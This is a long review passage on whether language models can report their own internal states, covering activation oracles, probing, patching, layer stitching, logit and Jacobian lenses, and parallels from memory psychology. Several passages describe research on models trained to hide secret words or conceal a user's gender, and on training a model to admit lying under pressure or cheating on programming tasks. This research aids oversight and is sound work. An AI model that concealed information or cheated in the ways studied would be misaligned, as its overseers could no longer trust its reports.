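No translation is needed when both readers receive only text. In another of Li, Guo and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. After the same training, Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. Before training, Qwen's were right in only 8.9%.

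To predict what it would answer without the hint, Qwen can work the question out again, with the same knowledge and the same mistakes. Llama has to learn from examples which questions Qwen gets wrong. Qwen's lead may therefore come only from the shared weights letting it repeat the computation, not from observing its own reasoning.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger lead. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied under pressure or cheated on a programming task. They also trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen. On types of tests not used in training, Qwen's average AUROC was 0.907, while the other two scored 0.684 and 0.647.

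Those two may have been poor choices for comparison, however. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 from the transcripts with none of this training, which reduces Qwen's lead from more than 0.22 to about 0.08. The outside model also scored higher than Qwen did when asked directly about itself before the training (0.776).

### A reader trained on a million examples

General-purpose readers are among the readers that need the most training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a model to answer any question about that model's activations, using about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Some examples were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the fine-tuned copy had to predict the words just before or after the text that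 had produced the activations. Training took 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

None of this training covered the information in the main tests. One test used copies of Gemma trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The activations in the oracle's training came only from the original Gemma. The oracle named the secret word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined internal activity.

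Reading "moon" therefore took either a million training examples or none, depending on how one counts. The reader learned a general translation from activations into words from a million examples, and it needs no further examples for each new fact. Neither number measures how accessible the word was to Gemma when it produced its own answers. A million examples may be enough to teach the reader a translation that Gemma never performed, and the reader needed no extra examples for "moon" only because the general translation happened to cover it.

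The number of examples isn't a stable measure of how much training the translation needs either, because results can vary with the mix of examples and the learning rate even when the model under examination stays the same. An oracle for Qwen trained on 400,000 examples did better on most tests when 60% of the examples were text prediction than when all of them were questions. With the narrowest training set, one learning rate gave 91% accuracy at detecting a user's gender from the activations of a model trained to conceal it, while the next best rate gave 65%.

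Even after extensive general training, a reader can miss most of the information. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. For the three open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. The models answered open questions about these people with more than 80% accuracy, so they had learned the facts. But their accuracy fell almost to chance on reworded yes-or-no questions, which suggests the activations may have encoded the facts only weakly.

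### Readers that miss what is there

More training on a particular model can make an oracle worse at reading it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, took copies of Qwen3-8B that each had one of five secret words and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. An oracle trained on the copy hiding "leaf" might be expected to specialise in finding "leaf". The reverse happened. For copies trained only to give hints, the oracles named the word as follows:

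| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word named (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94 |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71 |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35 |

Each oracle's failure was specific to the word it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite. This is probably because traces of "leaf" were present throughout the "leaf" oracle's training, while the correct answers had nothing to do with leaves. Ignoring those traces would not have hurt its training accuracy and might have improved it.

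Information about the secret word still reached the oracle's late layers, where a linear probe could identify the word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from only layers 18 to 23, the word's probability recovered more than with any other range of layers. Training on unrelated questions seems to have blocked the oracle from outputting the word. The evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse direct questions about the secret.

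The first oracle scored 94%, so the activations did encode the word, but an experimenter who had only the third oracle might have concluded that they barely did. A reader can therefore fail because of its own training, and training another reader on different activations is a practical way to check for this.

### What a reader can get from the text alone

A reader's success can also be misleading, because activations often preserve the text that produced them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from earlier evaluations of activation readers, such as which currency a country uses. The reader received activations from a text that mentions the country. The study compared it with the same model given only the text and no special training.

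| Model | Trained reader with activations (%) | Untrained model with text only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral-8B | 61 | 68 |

On average, then, access to the activations gave no advantage. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the activation reader on most of the six kinds of question. An activation reader could therefore succeed by recovering the country's name and supplying the currency from its own memory. The amount of training it needed would then reflect how hard it is to recover a text that the experimenter already had.

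To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with invented foods, sports and countries, and taught these facts only to the model under examination. The readers scored 0% on all six kinds of fact. When the researchers taught the reader about such people too, its average accuracy was 24%. But it averaged 27% when only the reader had learned the facts, so it was evidently answering from its own knowledge.

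The facts may still have been in the activations despite the 0% score, because these readers had much narrower training than the activation oracles. On a related set of facts, with real foods and sports assigned to people at random, the trained reader averaged about 4%, while Karvonen and colleagues' oracles reached about 14% on their own version of the set. That is still low, but the oracles could not have reached it from a text containing only a name.

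In the oversight study, too, the model that read transcripts outperformed an activation oracle, scoring 0.828 to the oracle's 0.796. This objection applies less to Llama's description of isolated features, because an isolated direction does not come from a particular text that Llama could recover.

### Learning a readout from examples in the prompt

A readout can also be learned without any change to the weights. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a running measure of their own brain activity. The procedure has four steps:

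1. The researchers choose a direction in the model's activation space.
2. They run many sentences through the model and label each one 0 or 1, according to how far its activations point in that direction.
3. They put some of these sentences and labels in a prompt.
4. They add a new sentence and ask the model for its label.

The examples in the prompt serve as the training set. The weights stay fixed, as they did when a hint brought out the word "unilateralism", so the model must already have had a way to produce the labels.

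Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately when given more examples. It learned fastest for a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. It was slower for directions chosen only because the activations varied a lot along them, and did worse still for directions with little variation. Its accuracy stayed well below that of an ideal observer with full access to the activations for every direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor only a small part of its internal activity.

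It is less clear whether the model gets the labels from the activations that define them or from what the text says, such as whether a sentence describes a kind act. In principle the text always determines the label, because the model computes its activations from the text. The number of training examples needed could distinguish a reader that uses the activations from one that uses the text.

Singh and colleagues trained probes on the model's input at layer 0, before any layer had processed it, with as many examples as the model had in its prompt. The probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy on the labels based on variation in the activations. These labels have no obvious meaning, but they could be learned from the words alone with the same number of examples, so the model's success on them is not evidence that it had read its later activations.

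### Changing the state while the text stays the same

A causal test avoids this problem. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, often after a false claim such as "The capital of France is New York." While a model reasoned, they measured how often they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from its internal states, and labelled each result low, medium or high. They then gave the model 30 example questions with these labels and asked it to label new ones.

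Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B were right in 42% to 54% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. When the two models' classes differed, each model predicted its own better than the other's. The models could have achieved both results without observing a present state. The classes came from an earlier run in which the model had reasoned about the question, so it could have estimated how it would respond, much as Qwen could rework its multiple-choice answers.

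Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found stronger evidence by injecting a state that encoded the false answer while the model read the question, leaving the text unchanged. Gemma then rated the false answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and "low" 20% of the time, down from 54%. Injecting an unrelated state made little difference. Thirty examples were therefore enough for an internal state to affect the report, without any weight changes.

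That is hard to reconcile with the view that this kind of report always needs a newly trained route. But the same result could come from a short route, in which making "New York" more prominent pushes the model towards a higher number without a separate process monitoring the strength of its beliefs. The researchers say only a study of the mechanism could settle this. The state also encodes a word the model already knows, so the result may not extend to states such as Ferrara's pain vector.

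### The pattern-matching objection

Two later studies pursued the objection that models learn patterns in the prompt instead of accessing their activations. Both tested whether a model can control its activations, not whether it can report them. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out that a model in Ji-An and colleagues' control task could raise its score on a "moral" direction just by writing about a kind act. So they had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. The score often rose, but it also rose when the feedback was random or rewarded the opposite direction. Aoki and colleagues found only small, inconsistent effects across four models and three datasets.

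That result fits the objection but doesn't prove that pattern matching explained the earlier success. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested the explanation more directly by having one model write sentences that they scored using another model's activations. They designed most of their 42 scores to be hard to guess from the text. Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. It moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, so its success gave no sign of special access to its own activations.

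When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed a small effect of 0.4 to 1.8 points by the thirtieth turn. Pattern matching can't explain these effects, because the models couldn't choose their words. But the effects were about a tenth the size of those with free writing, so a researcher who lets the text vary could easily credit self-access for a result that comes mostly from skill at the task.

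Baldelli and colleagues separate skill from self-access by testing every writer on every model. The same design would improve the comparison of explainers. Let *s(A,B)* be the score when model A explains model B after a fixed number of examples. For two models, the advantage of explaining oneself is

*[s(A,A) + s(B,B) − s(A,B) − s(B,A)] / 2*.

If A is a better explainer, both *s(A,A)* and *s(A,B)* rise, and the increases cancel. If A's activations are easier to describe, *s(A,A)* and *s(B,A)* rise, and those increases also cancel. Any loss from translating between the models doesn't cancel, because it lowers only the two scores in which one model explains the other. So experimenters would have to train the translation first, on as much unlabelled text as it needs, and then count the descriptions each reader requires.

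## Tracing where information stops on its way to the answer

Comparing readers shows which of them can use a model's internal state, but not where in the model the information stops. A successful adapter doesn't show this either, because it could have made its change anywhere between the text and the answer. Researchers can test a suspected location by changing the internal state there and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. If the only obstacle is a block in the last few layers, swapping them for layers without the block should let the model report the information. The swap should make no difference if nothing earlier in the model carries the information towards words.

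### Deleting what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of whether a model uses what a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors, and then deleted the directions the probe had used. For a direction *w* of length 1, the deletion is

*h′ = h − (w·h)w*,

after which *w·h′* is always 0. They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. With nothing deleted, it was right about 94% of the time.

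| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Words predicted afterwards (%) | Words predicted after deleting as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell where phrases start far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but BERT's output layer did just as well after that information was deleted. Earlier layers may have used the information, which then stayed in the vectors. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much deleting a property hurt performance.

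To remove grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 directions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions as a control cut it to 12.3%, so little of the drop can be due to losing grammatical relations. The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When they deleted a property from a middle layer, later layers could often recover some of it.

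Deletion is of limited use for studying why a model fails to report something. A model that never names an injected pain will still not name it after someone deletes the pain. To find what prevents the report, experimenters have to supply something the model lacks and see whether the report appears.

### Exchanging states and layers

Activation patching does this by copying internal states from one run into another:

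1. Run a donor model on a prompt and store its residual stream.
2. Run a recipient model on the same prompt up to a chosen layer.
3. Replace the recipient's residual stream with the donor's at chosen positions, and let the recipient finish.
4. Compare the result with what each model does when left alone.

The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

*(patched score − recipient's score) / (donor's score − recipient's score)*.

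The donor can also be the same model in another condition, as in Ferrara's proposed comparison of steered and unsteered runs.

Model stitching joins the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another. Stitching unrelated models requires a trained map between their coordinates, but stitching two checkpoints (saved copies) trained from the same pretrained weights usually doesn't. Without a map, stitching at a layer is the same as patching every position at that layer. Experimenters can vary the layer to find the depth at which two checkpoints differ, and patch selected positions to find where in the prompt the difference is.

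### Shifted thresholds and misordered evidence

Laubrock used both methods to find out why models misjudge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The study compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. It scored each text as log P("AI") − log P("human"), where P is the probability the model gave to each answer.

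Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates two reasons for wrong answers: a badly placed threshold and scores that don't distinguish the two classes. Suppose a model answers "AI" when a text scores above zero, and it gives two AI texts −1 and −2 and two human texts −3 and −4. It answers "human" every time, but a threshold of −2.5 would make every answer correct because both AI texts score higher than both human texts. If the AI and human texts swapped scores, no threshold would get more than half of the answers right.

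The measure of ordering is

*d′ = √2 · z(AUC)*,

where AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores above a random human one, and *z* converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means no discrimination, 1 means that the order is right in about 76% of pairs, and −1 means that it is wrong in about 76%. Moving the threshold leaves *d′* unchanged.

Probes had a median *d′* of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers often had a *d′* below zero. Post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, and post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chats.

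To check that the two measures behave as the theory requires, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer with either figure. Meanwhile, *d′* changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the models did not need any hidden information for this task. A probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats the wrong way round, because features typical of AI news were more common in the human chats. A model that judges every text by the same signs of AI writing could therefore be right about one collection and wrong about another, so a negative *d′* does not prove that the model reversed a correct internal signal.

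### An early change with a late effect

On identical prompts, post-trained models had a lower *d′* than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average fall of 0.34. Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of post-training for two models, Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 2. On the textbook summaries, the fall came almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. Stitching the checkpoints from before and after this stage gave the following values of *d′*.

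| Model | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Lower layers fine-tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Both models have 32 layers. For Apertus, "lower" means the first 8 in both combinations. For OLMo 2, it means the first 16 in the third row and the first 6 in the fourth.

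The lower layers determined how well each combination did, so fine-tuning had not merely added a filter near the output. If it had, the combination with fine-tuned upper layers would have done as badly as the fine-tuned model. The exact figures should be treated with caution because some combinations scored outside the range of the two original models. In a control task that fine-tuning had hardly affected, the combinations stayed close to the originals, but that task was much easier for the models.

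Patching then showed where in the prompt the difference was. At layer 16, giving fine-tuned Apertus the base model's states for the text left *d′* at about zero (−0.11). Giving it the base model's states for the question and answer cue after the text raised *d′* to 0.41, almost the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. The changed weights were in the early layers, but by the middle of the network their effect was at the positions that collect information from the text. In layers below the middle, the states of the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

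Information about the text reached the answer both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changed what the model took from the text and how that information affected the answer. This fits neither a block at the output nor a completely missing route from the text to the answer.

### Repairing the reading of "not"

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, with a *d′* of 4.54, the highest possible score on the test. The base models' own answers scored only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers scored 3.36 and 4.54, respectively.

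Laubrock also trained a probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models it ranked them backwards, which suggests that what had gone wrong was that the direction it learned tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

Patching traced the repair through OLMo 2. The table shows the share of the improvement that the base model gained from the fine-tuned model's states.

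| Layer | States of the statement (%) | States after the statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 36 |
| 12 | 82 | 37 |
| 14 | 67 | 52 |
| 16 | 33 | 97 |

At layer 12, for example, the patch raised the base model's *d′* from 0.34 to 2.59. The fine-tuned model had a *d′* of 3.09 on the same statements, so the patch closed 2.25 points of the 2.75-point gap. By layer 20 the states of the statement no longer mattered, and the last position alone accounted for 89% of the repair.

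So the base model's upper layers could already turn a well-encoded negated statement into a correct answer, and fine-tuning mostly changed how the statement was encoded when it reached them. A probe could not have shown this, because it decoded the statement's truth value perfectly from the base model's last position, even though the model's own layers made little use of that encoding.

The other models differed. In Apertus, the statement's states transferred at most 23% of the repair, and the positions after the statement carried 96% by layer 10. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question before the statement carried most of the repair one-third of the way through the layers. Changes in different places can evidently produce the same improvement in answers, and counting training examples would not show where those changes were.

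### Two thousand labels, in either direction

Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. That may be why fine-tuning helped the model judge truth but not authorship. To test the effect of training data directly, Laubrock trained OLMo 2's base model with rank-16 adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also included 1,994 authorship judgements of German news articles, with correct labels in one condition and random labels in another. The table gives *d′* averaged over three runs.

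| Texts judged after training | Correct labels | Random labels | No judgements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Chats | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

A probe on the correctly trained model separated the chats with a *d′* of 1.32, but an experimenter who tested the model itself only on the chats might conclude that it couldn't tell them apart. If the experimenter tested it only on the newspaper segments, they might conclude that a small amount of training had released a hidden ability.

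The likely explanation is that training tied the answers to the signal that separates AI news from human news, which the base model already encoded. A probe for that signal, trained on the base model, ranked the chats backwards, with a *d′* of −0.44. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the correctly trained models, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or strings of characters correlated with the correctly trained models' answers at only 0.32 and 0.43.

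A small amount of training was therefore enough to determine what the answer depended on, and for one kind of text it depended on the wrong thing. The experiment doesn't explain the original decline after post-training, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### A signal that weakens near the output

None of the authorship or truth results look like a late block. The best case for one comes from *Latent Introspection*, in which a prompt about introspection helped a Qwen model to detect injected concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues followed the model's answer through its 64 layers with the logit lens. This method applies the model's own output matrix, *W_U*, to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

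*softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))*.

Here *norm* is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer *ℓ*. The lens needs no training, so it can't have learned the answer from labels.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 during an earlier turn, removed the injection, and asked whether the model had detected one. Trials with and without an injection began to differ only around layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% after an injection. The signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept was present also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell. Two larger models showed the same weakening near the output.

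An output block would produce this pattern, in which the right answer forms and then fades. However, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on the last layers. They suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, that pretraining may have made claims to such abilities improbable, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". The drop might also be part of how the model normally arrives at a calibrated answer. Stitching could help test the first suggestion. If post-training put a denial into the last three layers, replacing them with the base model's should let more of the signal through.

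*Latent Introspection* describes a related experiment by Macar and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B. When they removed the directions involved in refusing requests, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a direction is unlikely to create a new route from the information to the answer, so this is good evidence that something was suppressing a report the model could otherwise make. But they found no such ability in base models, so post-training seems to have helped create the ability as well as suppress it.

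The wording of the question also affects how much information gets through. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the average of the model's accuracy with and without an injection was 68% to 84%, and it was highest with meaningless filler text in the prompt. When the question correctly described the injection, the average was 42% to 70%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because the block depends so much on wording, it is unlikely to be a simple switch.

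The same lens could help distinguish an output block from a missing route in the case of Ferrara's pain vector. Ferrara's probes could still detect the injected state at the last layer, but that state may not have been in a form connected with the word "pain". If the lens showed "pain" becoming probable in the middle layers and then fading, that would favour an output block. If "pain" never became probable, a missing route would be more likely, provided the lens could decode those layers correctly.

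### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose a middle layer encodes "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers move that signal to (0, 1), which the output matrix maps to "spider". If the output matrix maps (1, 0) to "table", the logit lens will output "table" for the middle layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for such changes. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the amount by which each number in the final residual stream changes when one slightly changes each number at layer *ℓ*. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts:

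*J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]*.

The average runs over positions *t* and over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might say later. The lens then reads a state as

*lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))*.

The logit lens is the special case in which *J_ℓ* leaves the vector unchanged. In the spider example, *J_ℓ* would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) before the output matrix is applied.

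Averaging over many prompts shows what a state generally disposes the model to say, without effects specific to one context. Nobody has to label the prompts by topic, such as pain or spiders, and one matrix per layer covers every token in the vocabulary. Measured by labelled examples, then, this readout needs no training. Because the lens is derived from effects on the output, it measures something closer to the model's own access to information than a probe does.

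Gurnee and colleagues checked the readings by changing the model's activations. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the residual stream, the model said "Rugby".

They then took vectors for whole concepts, made much as in *Steering Awareness*, and split each into a combination of a few directions from the lens and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. When they used it for the exchange, the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, rescaled to the same strength. Results were similar when they injected concepts.

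A probe could therefore easily identify a concept from the 93% that contributes almost nothing to the report. If Ferrara's pain vector lay almost entirely in that part, we would expect perfect probe accuracy and no reports of pain. The adapter would then work by translating the state into the reportable format. Researchers could check this by splitting the pain vector the same way and looking for "pain" in the lens before and after training.

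### Information that becomes reportable when needed

Gurnee and colleagues also tested when a model becomes able to report its running count of the characters in a line. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a regular width and three tasks. Here are the results for one passage.

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Answer | Answer after exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties |
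|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | The same place |
| Give the number of characters in a line | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The model needed the line's length for all three tasks, but the length appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for it. The weights were the same throughout. Ten other passages gave much the same results.

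A model may be able to report information that is missing from the lens during one task, because it may move that information into a reportable format only when a task requires it. This can't fully explain Ferrara's result, because Ferrara did ask about the injected state. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what brings information into the reportable format, so the mechanism may work for line lengths but not for artificial vectors.

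A reading can also be blank because the lens failed. The lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. It can list "spider" and "legs" but can't show how the model relates them. The derivative describes small changes, and its average may be wrong for a particular prompt or a large injection. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise, and it isn't clear whether those layers hold nothing reportable or the lens can't read them.

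### Tuning one component at a time

In a model that answers questions about images, information can be lost in any of three components. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a smaller component called a projector converts them for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested such models on six visual tasks, including finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another. The models often did no better than chance, although their encoders' vectors contained the information they needed.

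Fu and colleagues considered three explanations: the visual information fades on its way through the model, the prompt is badly worded, or the language model fails to use the information. Probe accuracy stayed close to the encoder's throughout the model, which is evidence against fading. Trained vectors placed before the question helped only somewhat, so the prompt's wording could not be the whole problem. When the researchers tuned the components separately, tuning the language model brought substantial improvements. It also did the most to increase attention to the image and to overcome the model's habit of preferring certain multiple-choice answers whatever the image showed. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret visual representations.

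Tuning a component shows that changing it is enough to improve the answers, but the original fault could be elsewhere. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled some of the attention that normally enriches the visual vectors, and the language model largely made up for the loss. A tuned language model might similarly compensate for a poor encoder. This is less likely in Fu and colleagues' case, because their probing showed that the information was intact.

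*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) used probes to find which parts of an image belong together. The information the probes could recover increased over the first two-thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply. For tasks like this, the late layers may lose visual information as well as fail to use it.

An intervention without training gives more direct evidence that information already has a route to the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used masking to emphasise the image regions that a model's deep layers treat as evidence, which improved accuracy in several model families. Since the weights did not change, the models must already have been able to use those regions, but the regions had too little influence on the answer.

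*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do best when they can match what they see to a clear concept in language, and struggle when they have to match small regions or shapes that have no name. On this explanation, the fact that a picture contains a dog may reach a model's answer more easily than the details needed to compare two patches of the dog's fur.

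## Recovered memories, retrained blindsight and the meaning of accessible

Psychologists can't swap parts between two people's brains the way researchers can swap layers between two copies of a language model. To find out what a person retains but cannot report, they give hints or further training and measure how much the person needs before they can report it. Psychologists began doing this in the nineteenth century and ran into many of the difficulties that now arise with adapters.

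### Savings in relearning

In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus wanted to measure what remains of a memory that no longer comes to mind at all. Using himself as the subject, he learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them to the same standard. He measured what he had retained by how much less time the relearning took.

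Most of his 163 tests used eight lists. If the lists took *L* seconds to learn at first and *WL* seconds to relearn, the saving is *D = L − WL*. As a percentage of the original work, it is

*Q = 100D / (L − 85)*.

The 85 is the number of seconds he spent on the final recitations, which he didn't count as learning. *L* and *WL* both include those seconds, so they cancel out in *D*, and he only had to subtract them from *L*. Suppose the lists took 1,085 seconds at first and 735 seconds the next day. Then *D* is 350 and *Q* is 35%. His actual figure after one day was 33.7%. After a month he still saved about a fifth of the work.

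Ebbinghaus described three rival accounts of forgetting. In the first, old images survive unchanged but later ones cover them. In the second, images weaken into tendencies to recreate them. In the third, a complex memory breaks into pieces and loses the connections between them. The first resembles an output block, and the third resembles a missing route. All three allow relearning to take less work than the original learning, so Ebbinghaus could measure the saving and put off choosing between them.

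Practice at learning lists could also have made him faster the second time. In the 1970s the psychologist Thomas Nelson found a way around this problem. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) explains and extends Nelson's method. People learned pairs of numbers and nouns, such as 17–DOCTOR and 44–BOOK, and came back later for a memory test. Nelson then showed them again some of the pairs they had missed. He shuffled the numbers and nouns of the other missed pairs to make new ones, such as 44–CHAIR.

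General practice should help equally with old and new pairs. Familiarity with the words should too, because the new pairs contain words from the original list. Only a remaining trace of the link between a particular number and noun should give the old pairs an advantage. In 1978 Nelson found this advantage even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognize.

Groninger and Groninger repeated the test with 35 students, two to four weeks after they had learned 20 pairs. The table covers only pairs the students could neither recall nor recognize. It shows how they did after one five-second look at each old or new pair.

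| Test after one further look | Old pairs (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled within eight seconds | 38.3 | 25.3 |
| Recalled with no time limit | 38.3 | 31.3 |
| Recognized | 46.0 | 33.7 |

The comparison may even understate the savings. Some of the forgotten pairs were probably hard to link, and shuffling broke up those combinations.

These figures are good evidence that traces of some pairs had survived, but only because they average over about 500 pairs. Recall within eight seconds was about 1.5 times as likely for an old pair as for a new one, so a student relearning one particular pair at a single glance would be weak evidence that any trace of it had remained.

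Groninger and Groninger suggest two explanations. The second look may have strengthened a trace too weak for either recall or recognition, or it may have brought back an intermediate idea. For example, a student who had linked 49 to MONEY through the gold rush of 1849 might no longer think of the gold rush on seeing 49 alone, but might do so on seeing 49 and MONEY together. Neither explanation involves a link from the number to the word that was complete but blocked at the end.

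Nelson, Gerler and Narens used relearning to test whether people were right when they felt they knew answers they could not recall (*Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, 1984).

### Available and accessible memories

People who relearn something see the answer again, so they may be rebuilding a link instead of uncovering one. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, gave people a hint instead. They played lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to 929 high-school students. A category name came before each word or group of words, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon", but the students had to remember only the words.

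Half of the students then wrote down what they remembered in booklets that listed the category names, and the other half in booklets with blank lines. The students had not known which booklet they would get. Both groups had learned the same material in the same way, so any difference had to arise in retrieval.

The category names helped most when the list had 48 words, each from a different category. Students given the names recalled 19.8 more words on average, or 126% more. The gain was smaller for shorter lists and for lists with more words in each category. It was not statistically significant for 12 words with four per category.

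Students given the category names might have guessed words that fitted the categories. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this using the list of 24 words in groups of four, where the names made the smallest significant difference. Students with the names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Judging by how often people think of the listed words when given only the category, 0.16 of those extra words should have been right by luck. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

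They also identified the stage at which retrieval had failed. On lists with two or four words per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, whether or not they were given the category names. The names helped students recall categories they would otherwise have missed entirely, but not more words within each category.

Tulving and Pearlstone call information *available* if it is in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. For the students with blank lines, many words were available but not accessible. In these terms, anyone who concludes that X was accessible because a readout needed little training is relying on evidence that X was available.

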